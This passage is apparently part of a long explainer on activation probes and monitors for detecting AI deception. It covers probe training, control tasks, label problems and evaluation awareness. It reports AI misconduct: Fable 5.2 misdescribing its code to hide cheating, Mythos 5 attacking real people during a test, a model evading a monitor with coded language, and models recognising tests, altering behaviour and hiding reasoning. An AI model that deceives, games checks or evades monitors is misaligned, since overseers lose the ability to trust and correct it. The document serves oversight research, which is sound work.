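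An assessor for misbehaviour by the model itself may have only a handful of positive examples to train on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested ways to train probes with so few, partly on spam emails. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one to ten spam emails, training on 1,750 ordinary emails rather than an equal number raised the AUC by an average of 0.045. With 50 or more spam emails, the average gain disappeared.

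They also had a language model write extra spam. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the style of the generated emails.

To train a probe to detect dishonesty, Tyagi and Heimersheim first checked whether the observed model could answer a question correctly. They might ask it when the Eiffel Tower was completed, then ask again after the user mentioned that their boss believed a wrong date. They kept the example only if the first answer was correct, because otherwise the probe might have learned to detect ignorance instead of dishonesty.

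### Choosing layers and tokens

The researchers then run the model on every example and save its activations. This step adds almost no computation once the probe is in use, because the model computes the activations anyway, but it can require a lot during training. Kramár and colleagues found that training on very long prompts took 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in their chips' memory.

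No theory predicts which layer will work best. Kramár and colleagues took one from the middle of the model. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of Llama's 80 by cross-validation, which means splitting the examples into several parts and scoring the probe on each part after training it on the others. If you try 80 layers, the best score will be partly luck, so *Why2Speak* (2026) chose the layer using only the training data and did not use the test examples until the end. Near-copies can also inflate a score if they are split between the training and test data, so *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) kept related code samples on the same side of the split.

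A message has one vector per token, but the probe has to give one score for the whole message. The simplest option is to use only the last token's vector. In most language models, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the entire text. Another option is to score every token and average the scores. The token scores also show which words raised the average, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used them to colour the text as a heat map.

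Averaging works badly when the important part of a message is short. Suppose a message has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 6 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.93, so the message looks harmless. Taking the maximum gives 6 and catches it, but a harmless message with a single stray token at 6 gets the same score. McKenzie and colleagues introduced a compromise that averages the scores in a short sliding window and takes the highest result. With a window of ten tokens, the suspicious message still scores 6, while the harmless one scores only −0.3.

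An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It has two lists of weights, *q* and *v*, and calculates

score = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*v*·*h*ⱼ), with *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*h*ₖ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector of token *j*, and a product such as *v*·*h*ⱼ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *v* determines each token's contribution and *q* determines its weight. If three tokens have contributions of −1, −1 and 4, their plain average is about 0.7. If *q*·*h*ⱼ is 0 for the first two and 2 for the third, the third token gets 79% of the weight and the score rises to about 2.9.

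When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, attention probes worked best overall during development, but only slightly better than averaging. Last-token probes did consistently badly, perhaps because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens. Even an ordinary attention probe missed most of these attacks, but combining attention with a sliding window worked much better.

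Whether a probe works also depends on the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect whether a prompt looked like a test. Reading the last token worked for five of the six models. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the probe's accuracy was close to chance at all but the first few layers, so the researchers also tried averaging over all the tokens. Someone who had tested only that model, using only the last token, might have concluded that the model did not represent whether a prompt looked like a test.

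### Fitting the classifier and setting a threshold

The standard choice is a linear probe:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*)

The vector *h* contains the activations, *w* has one weight for each of them, and *b* shifts the result up or down. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the examples:

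*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The training label *y* is 1 or 0, and the loss is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Training reduces the loss by repeatedly adding η(*y* − *p*)*h* to *w* and η(*y* − *p*) to *b*, where η is the learning rate.

In an example with only two activations, *h* = (0.8, 0.3), a probe has *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. If the training label is 1, the error *y* − *p* is 0.31. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become about (2.25, −0.91) and *b* becomes −0.19. The same activations now give a sum of about 1.34 and a probability of about 0.79, and the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.23.

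Training a linear probe can't get stuck at a false low point in the loss, as Alain and Bengio note, but the probe can still overfit, which means fitting accidents of the training examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which would fit its training data perfectly even if the labels were meaningless. The researchers added a penalty for large weights and scored the probe only on examples it had not trained on. They also shuffled the training labels 200 times and reran the whole procedure each time to see how high the score could get by chance.

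A linear probe cannot detect some patterns, such as a concept that is present only when exactly one of two activations is high, because no weighted sum can separate the cases. A larger probe can, because it is a small neural network with one or more layers between the activations and the score. A larger probe's performance depends more on its random starting values, so Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. But the choice of design made about 13 times as much difference as picking the best of the 100 versions.

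Finally, someone has to set the threshold score that triggers a response. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a legitimate cybersecurity question. They then tested the threshold on a different kind of data. For ordinary traffic, for example, they set it on requests unrelated to programming and tested it on requests about programming. If they had used the same data for both, the test would have shown only how well the threshold fit the examples used to choose it.

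### Does the probe read the concept or compute it?

A probe that passes all these tests may still be identifying a concept that the model itself has not identified, like a blueberry detector that recognises the berries from what remains of the picture. In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke compares such a probe to a mind-reader who knows German and finds a pattern for German verbs in the brain of someone who cannot read the language. Goedecke concludes that the more sophisticated a probe is, the less we should trust it.

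Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the problem. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict the part of speech of each word from a list of 45. They then created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list. If "dog" happened to get the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

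selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real parts of speech, but it could memorise nearly any set of tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs during training, did not reliably help, though it was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time.

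Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to this method. One type of probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Part of its success on random tags may come from the observed model's activations, because they contain each word's identity, which determines its tag. The control task assumes that this success can come only from the probe. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, although high selectivity is reassuring.

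The shortcut can also be a state's position in the text, rather than the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

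Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a typical one, which has the same form as a linear probe but uses word counts instead of activations, with rare words weighted more heavily. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer.

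This comparison can make a probe's result less impressive. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described 63.6% of the time, but a word-counting classifier reached 54.6%, so the activations added only nine points. The gap was much larger against guessing, which would score 10%, or training on shuffled labels, which scored 10.6%. Activations add more when the answer depends on how words combine, as when "not bad" is praise. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method based on activations distinguished positive from negative opinions with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts.

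Word counting is a weak baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) also used a stronger text classifier, based on numerical summaries of whole sentences, and tested the probes and text classifiers on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes sorted each query in three ways and got all three right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. An even better text classifier might close the gap, because the activations are calculated from the text and a powerful enough classifier could in principle work out anything they contain.

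Researchers can also compare a trained network with an untrained one. Alain and Bengio trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from the activations of a network whose connections still had random values. The probes had an error rate of 2%, compared with 8% when trained on the raw pictures. Random calculations can make information easier to extract, so a high score on a trained model is weak evidence of what it has learned until researchers have tried an untrained one. AlphaZero passes this test for Stockfish's overall score, which probes could hardly predict until the network had trained for thousands of steps.

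### Does the observed system use what the probe finds?

As with the blueberry detector, only interfering with the activations can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. One method removes whatever the probe relies on. A linear probe's weights *w* define a direction, and the part of a vector *h* that lies along it can be subtracted:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

In the worked example, with the original weights, *h*·*w* is 1.3 and ‖*w*‖² is 2² + (−1)² = 5. Subtracting 1.3/5 = 0.26 times *w* from (0.8, 0.3) leaves (0.28, 0.56). The dot product of this vector with *w* is 0, so the probe now outputs σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, as it would for any other example altered this way. The model continues its calculation from the altered vector.

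In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the same information along another. So they trained a probe, removed its directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

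Any damage to the vectors might make BERT worse, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows four of the six properties they studied.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | BERT's word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
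| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than the random control did. Giving BERT the correct parts of speech again and retraining its final step fully restored its accuracy, which suggests that the missing information had caused the drop. Probes also detected the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

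Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also needs grammatical relations to predict words. That result is less convincing, because they had to remove 738 of the 768 dimensions in each vector to erase those relations. Removing 738 random dimensions reduced accuracy nearly as much, and giving back the correct relations restored only part of what was lost.

The result for phrases comes from an experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to repeat it. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 58%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control. BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess. It may also have used them in earlier layers, before the point where the researchers removed them, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

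Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that a model that behaves the same after information is removed may still use that information. It may have a second copy elsewhere, or a copy in a form that linear probes cannot detect. A change in behaviour can also be misleading, because the removal may have taken out related concepts or produced activations unlike any the model has processed before. McGrath and colleagues mention the risk of unfamiliar activations as a reason for caution about such experiments on AlphaZero.

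Researchers can also insert information instead of removing it, using a method that Barez and colleagues describe called activation patching. To test a probe for favourable opinions, they could run the model on a favourable film review, save the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction, and substitute it when the model reads a hostile review. If the model then describes the hostile review as positive, the activations along that direction are enough to affect its answer. This result would hold only for the layer and token they chose, and it depends on the probe being simple. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to follow any scheme the researchers choose.

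They recommend using probes mainly to suggest hypotheses for experiments like these. They accept probes for early detection when a further check follows, but advise against using them to judge a model's safety. Sharkey and colleagues are somewhat more permissive, and accept that correlation alone can be enough if it still holds in the cases where people will use the probe.

Whether the model uses the pattern that a probe detects matters more for some questions than for others. Google's probes for cyberattacks are meant to detect a property of the prompt. If a pattern reliably appears when someone asks for help with an attack, the probe is useful whether or not Gemini uses that pattern. With deception, the developers want to know about the model's own plan. A probe might instead have learned to detect the subject of the lies in its training examples, or the tone of the conversations they came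 from. If the model can deceive someone without the pattern that the probe relies on, the probe may miss the deception.

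## How can anyone label a thought that nobody can observe?

A probe for deception learns from examples of the observed system deceiving someone and examples of it being honest, and somebody has to decide which are which. People can see the system's inputs and outputs. They can also record the activations in between, but anyone who could already recognize a deceptive thought in the activations would not need a probe. Every training label is therefore a guess about the system's thoughts based on its inputs and outputs, and the probe learns whatever best predicts that guess.

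Facts about the input are enough for Google's cyberattack probes, but they are a poor guide to what the AI is attending to, as with the blueberry detector. They are even less useful for detecting deception, because they show at most that the system had a motive or an opportunity to deceive. For example, if researchers labelled every question about an embarrassing mistake as a case of deception, the resulting detector would identify embarrassing questions rather than deception.

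### Instructed lies, judged behaviour and self-reports

The easiest way to collect examples of lying is to tell a language model to answer some questions falsely and others truthfully, then label each answer according to the instruction. But the instruction also affects the model's activations during the answer, so a probe trained on those activations can match the labels by detecting the instruction to lie. Test examples made in the same way would not reveal this mistake, and the probe might miss lies that a system tells without being instructed to.

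Researchers can instead let the system work normally and judge its behaviour afterwards. These labels come from things the system really did, but they are only as accurate as the judge. For example, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Automatic graders marked a few runs as cheating, but after reading Fable's descriptions of its solutions, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that Fable had reported slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. This hid a material difference in what the code did, so a reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have labelled those runs honest.

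Asking the system is no safer. A system that is lying has a reason to hide it, and even a system with no motive to lie may give answers that don't match whatever guides its actions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Labels for a probe meant to detect "this plan hurts real people" could therefore differ depending on whether they were based on the model's reasoning, its answers or its actions.

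### Labelled video and the first-person problem

Byrnes suggests having a brain-like AGI watch YouTube videos that people have labelled throughout to show when each Thought Assessor should be active. The assessors would learn to predict those labels from the AGI's thoughts. Before putting the AGI to work, the developers would turn off the labels and freeze the assessors by setting their error signals to zero. Byrnes is not sure this would work, and thinks the AGI might have to return to the labelled videos occasionally as its knowledge grows.

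This plan seems reasonable for many words in the dictionary. An AGI that watches a video of an aardvark is probably thinking about aardvarks, though the label may be wrong if its attention wanders, as with the blueberry detector. Deception is harder to label. The videos show Alice deceiving Bob, so the assessor learns to respond to deception in general. It might raise an alarm whenever the AGI reads a detective novel or helps a user spot a scam. Nobody would know whether it also responds when the AGI itself plans to deceive someone, because the training data contain no such case.

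Byrnes calls this the first-person problem, and it gets worse if the assessor also shapes what the AGI wants. He would congratulate a developer whose AGI dislikes being deceptive itself. But an AGI that dislikes it when *people* are deceptive has a reason to interfere with anyone who might lie, and he would tell its developer to shut it down before it escapes human control and kills everyone.

Byrnes has no solution. Human brains manage some version of the conversion, since a teenager whose friends all wear green lipstick may start wanting to wear it too. He wrote a series of essays on how people form a sense of self, partly to find out how this works, but ended up with only a vague idea and little hope that it would succeed in an AGI. A reader proposed showing the AI labelled videos of itself. People may learn who they are largely from how their friends describe them, and an AI called Joe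 could similarly learn that "I am being honest" means that observers would call Joe honest. This ties the label to the right individual, but it requires footage of Joe lying, which someone would have to fake unless Joe had actually lied.

The other option is to let the AGI act and label what it does. Byrnes finds this scary because the actions might be dangerous, and because the labels cannot separate "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI got caught saying something dishonest".

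The second problem is worse than ambiguity because some of the labels are wrong. Suppose the AGI lies in 100 conversations out of 1,000, and reviewers notice 60 of the lies. They label those 60 conversations as dishonest and the other 940 as honest. A perfect lie detector would disagree with the labels 40 times. A detector that responds only to lies that reviewers can notice would agree with every label, so training favours it. The 40 missed lies are also likely to be the most skilful. Byrnes considers whether it might be enough for an AGI to want both to be honest and to avoid getting caught, but still regards the method as fraught.

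### When the truth and human belief agree

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general form of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the security camera will show. If burglars steal the diamond and fool the camera, the AI may still represent the fact that the diamond is gone. Its developers would like a second model, which the report calls a reporter, to act as an assessor that can answer questions in words. The reporter would read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

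People can supply correct answers only when they can work out what happened. Here are some cases they might meet.

| What happens | The diamond is there | People who watch the video believe it is there | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar tries the door and gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No |
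| A burglar takes it and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | No | Yes | None, or a wrong "yes" |

In the first three rows, the second and third columns are identical. A reporter that translates what the AI represents about the diamond gets all three right, and so does one that works out what a person would conclude from the video. Only the last row could distinguish the two reporters, but people cannot label it. Collecting more cases like the first three would not help, however many there were. If the last case were included in the training data with a label of "yes", it would count against the truthful reporter, just as the 40 unnoticed lies count against a perfect lie detector.

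Better investigators would help up to a point. Someone who inspects the lens can label the last row correctly, and a reporter trained on that label can no longer rely on what an ordinary viewer would think. But it could still rely on what a careful investigator would think, so the same problem would return whenever a trick fools careful investigators.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered training methods that favour one reporter over the other, such as penalising complicated or slow reporters. Simulating a person's reasoning takes work, so the truthful reporter might be simpler. But if the AI's picture of the world is very different from ours, translating it could be harder than predicting what a person will say. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and found a counterexample to each one they tried. So a good score on the labelled cases is no evidence of which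 reporter training has produced, though ordinary training may still produce the truthful one.

### Training on consistency instead of answers

One response is to do without human answers. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, relied on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They wrote each question in two versions, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "no", and recorded the language model's activations for both. They then adjusted each group so that a probe couldn't simply detect which answer was attached. The probe gives each version a probability *p* of being true, and training reduces

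*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts encouraged a model to answer wrongly, so the probe was not just copying the model's output. Outside information is still needed to determine which of the probe's two labels means "true", because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves *L* unchanged.

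But truth isn't the only thing that is consistent. A sensible person who believes X does not also believe not-X, so "humans believe X" satisfies the same formula. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, can be used to build a probe that satisfies it perfectly. The probe could output 1 for *x*⁺ and 0 for *x*⁻ when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of *L* would then be exactly 0, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

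A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations represent the right combination of property and answer, so the proof alone doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. When they added irrelevant words to the prompts at random, the probes sometimes sorted the prompts by those words. When they added a fictional character's opinion, the probes could pick up the opinion instead of the correct answer, which is close to what we would fear in the vault example.

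### Testing on models built to be unreliable

Researchers can test whether a probe learns the truth or something that merely agrees with it, provided they know the answers and the model gives wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The models answered correctly when the name was "Alice".

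The researchers then trained a probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, where the correct answer and the model's answer nearly always agreed, and tested it on harder questions with Bob. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's errors, but the best method mostly did not. On a scale where 0% means no better than the model's answers for Bob and 100% means as good as its answers for Alice, it scored 89%, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. Probes on the middle layers worked particularly well.

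This is the best evidence that training can favour the truth even when the labels leave the matter open. But the researchers could still answer the hard questions, unlike the one about the photograph over the lens. Mallen and colleagues had also trained the models to make errors when a keyword appeared. The same models learned to answer correctly for Alice, so the right answers were probably easy to find inside them. A system trained throughout to say what people believe may store its knowledge in a form that is harder to find, or may never work out the truth.

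### Using a little knowledge of the mechanism

Burns hoped that a language model would contain only a few features that behave like truth. If so, developers could find them all and would need very little extra information to choose the right one. Even a rough understanding of how the network works might be enough.

If the developers find two features that both match their labels, they can check what each one depends on. A feature that depends on earlier features about people and their opinions is more likely to represent "humans believe X", so they can discard it. If they can't tell which is which, they can require every candidate to mark a statement as true before accepting it. The photograph over the lens would fail that test, because the truth feature would be low. But the test would also reject some true statements. If 20 candidates each wrongly reject 2% of true statements, and their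 errors are independent, only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of true statements would pass.

Something like this has worked on images. In the Waterbirds collection, most pictures of water birds have water in the background, so the labels don't show whether a classifier should look at the bird or the background. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) worked out roughly which parts of an image model dealt with texture, colour or location. They removed the parts that seemed to deal with location, and the model became better at recognising birds on the wrong background without any new labels.

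It is doubtful how far this carries over to truth. Recognising a bird is so easy that a model can still do it after losing much of its network. People also know in advance that scenery is irrelevant, and can recognise a part of the network that handles it. A large language model might contain 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no obvious place to draw the line. The calculations behind those features might be just as hard to separate, or none of the features might represent truth in the cases that matter. Developers could also apply the same checks to ordinary trained probes, so features found by taking a network apart have no obvious advantage. The approach also depends on some of the real interpretability that assessors were supposed to make unnecessary.

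### The shortage of verified deception

Developers will want to test whichever remedy they choose on real deception before relying on it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the examples this would require. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. This excludes mistakes and other false statements that aren't meant to mislead.

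Biologists face a similar difficulty with animals. A stick insect deceives birds with the shape of its body, which it does not choose. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without knowing what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To distinguish a learned habit like the dog's from an attempt to change someone's beliefs, an experimenter has to change the situation, for example by making the owner visibly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

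Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal something, or acquired a reflex for writing harsher summaries of some people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but finding out would take a separate investigation. By the same reasoning, the errors that Mallen and colleagues attached to the name "Bob" look more like the dog's behaviour than the poker player's.

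Role-play also makes it hard to label a reply as honest or dishonest. MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, includes one in which the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was, but its reply began with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". Under MASK, the reply would count as dishonest, although it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it frequently guessed an AI safety researcher.

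In another case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon. The prompt allowed only a one-letter reply. Gemma, a smaller Google model, chose a wrong letter and often then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably caught between refusing and obeying the format, since a model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to have confessed at once.

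A prompt can also change what the model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. Roleplay as the secret agent and other MASK characters almost always ended after the message "You can stop roleplaying now". If researchers had labelled every "I am Qwen" as a lie, they would have trained their probe to classify as lies statements that Gemini, as far as anyone could tell, accepted as true.

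Labelling thoughts is generally difficult because an observer has to work out beliefs, desires and actions together. Someone who knows what an animal wants, usually food or safety, can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, people are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires, and a chatbot's only actions are more words. An agent that writes code or uses tools gives them more evidence. The mismatch between Fable's code and its description of the code is something a chatbot can't provide, but a reader still has to decide whether Fable meant to mislead.

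Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the shortage and found none of them sufficient:

- Researchers could look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead. Such statements are easier to collect, but the questions about role-play and changed beliefs come back. People can also deceive without a false statement, by leaving something out, so the researchers might have to question the model afterwards and test its answers.
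- They could train a model on documents describing a made-up fact, so that they know what it believes. The belief doesn't always take hold, especially if the fact is implausible. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest way of checking that it is there.
- They could collect deception that occurs in ordinary use. Such cases tend to have more possible explanations, and many may turn out to be reflexes.

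The most tempting shortcut is to label a model's thoughts using the reasoning it writes before it answers. If it writes that it intends to deceive the user, labelling it deceptive is fairly safe, but any deception it doesn't write down is labelled honest. Since every positive example contains a written intention to deceive, a probe trained on these labels may detect only the writing. Smith and colleagues accepted such labels for the models of 2025, which could not carry out complicated plans without writing them down.

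That dependence is weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are declining, some faster than they had expected. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to.

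The shortage harms testing more than training. Smith and colleagues don't deny that a probe trained on role-play might detect strategic deception well, but they argue that nobody could show that it did. A company is unlikely to halt a product because of an alarm that nobody has been able to check.

### When the system suspects a test

Most examples of deception come from staged scenarios, and their value as labels depends partly on whether the model believes the scenarios are real. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from pre-release tests of models. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技 reported, though it may not have concluded that it was in all of those runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was more definite, writing in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

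Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), uses a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the report gives little idea of how the choices changed.

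A model's suspicion that it is being tested can lead researchers to mislabel both deceptive and honest examples. If a model lies in a scenario that it recognises as staged, researchers label the example as deception, but the model may have been playing along with people it didn't expect to fool. If it behaves well because it suspects a test, but would otherwise have lied, researchers label the example as honest, although the activations may contain the kind of calculation that they want the probe to detect. When the deceptive examples are staged and the honest ones come from ordinary conversations, the probe can also separate them by detecting suspicion of a test. Staging both kinds would remove that shortcut, but the training examples would still include no lies told by a model that believed the situation was real.

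A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not always change its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Staged scenarios can therefore produce misbehaviour that would be rarer in real use, as well as hide misbehaviour.

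A small experiment by peralice is consistent with this. In one environment that invites cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the previous model, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. The line may have had an effect because it partly reveals the test's purpose. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's would remove most of the positive examples that a probe could learn from.

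Researchers could discard every run in which the model mentions a test. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of 1,000 runs, they would keep 40, and if one in ten of those involved deception, they would have four positive examples. Even in those four, the model might have recognised the test without saying so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internals of a Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no sign of this in its written reasoning. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

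Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep such runs and treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned that way about real people. That advice suits a probe for attacks, since the attack happened whatever the model believed about its targets. But a probe for deception needs a label for what the model believed, and the incident gives no reliable way to assign one.

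## How accurate are assessors on current language models?

Probes can detect from a model's activations that a user wants help with a cyberattack, and Google uses them for this in Gemini. They are much less dependable at detecting whether the model itself is lying. Some detectors that were nearly perfect on lies the model had been told to tell did little better than guessing on other lies. How accurate a probe must be to be useful also depends on how rare the problem is.

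### Why most alarms can be false

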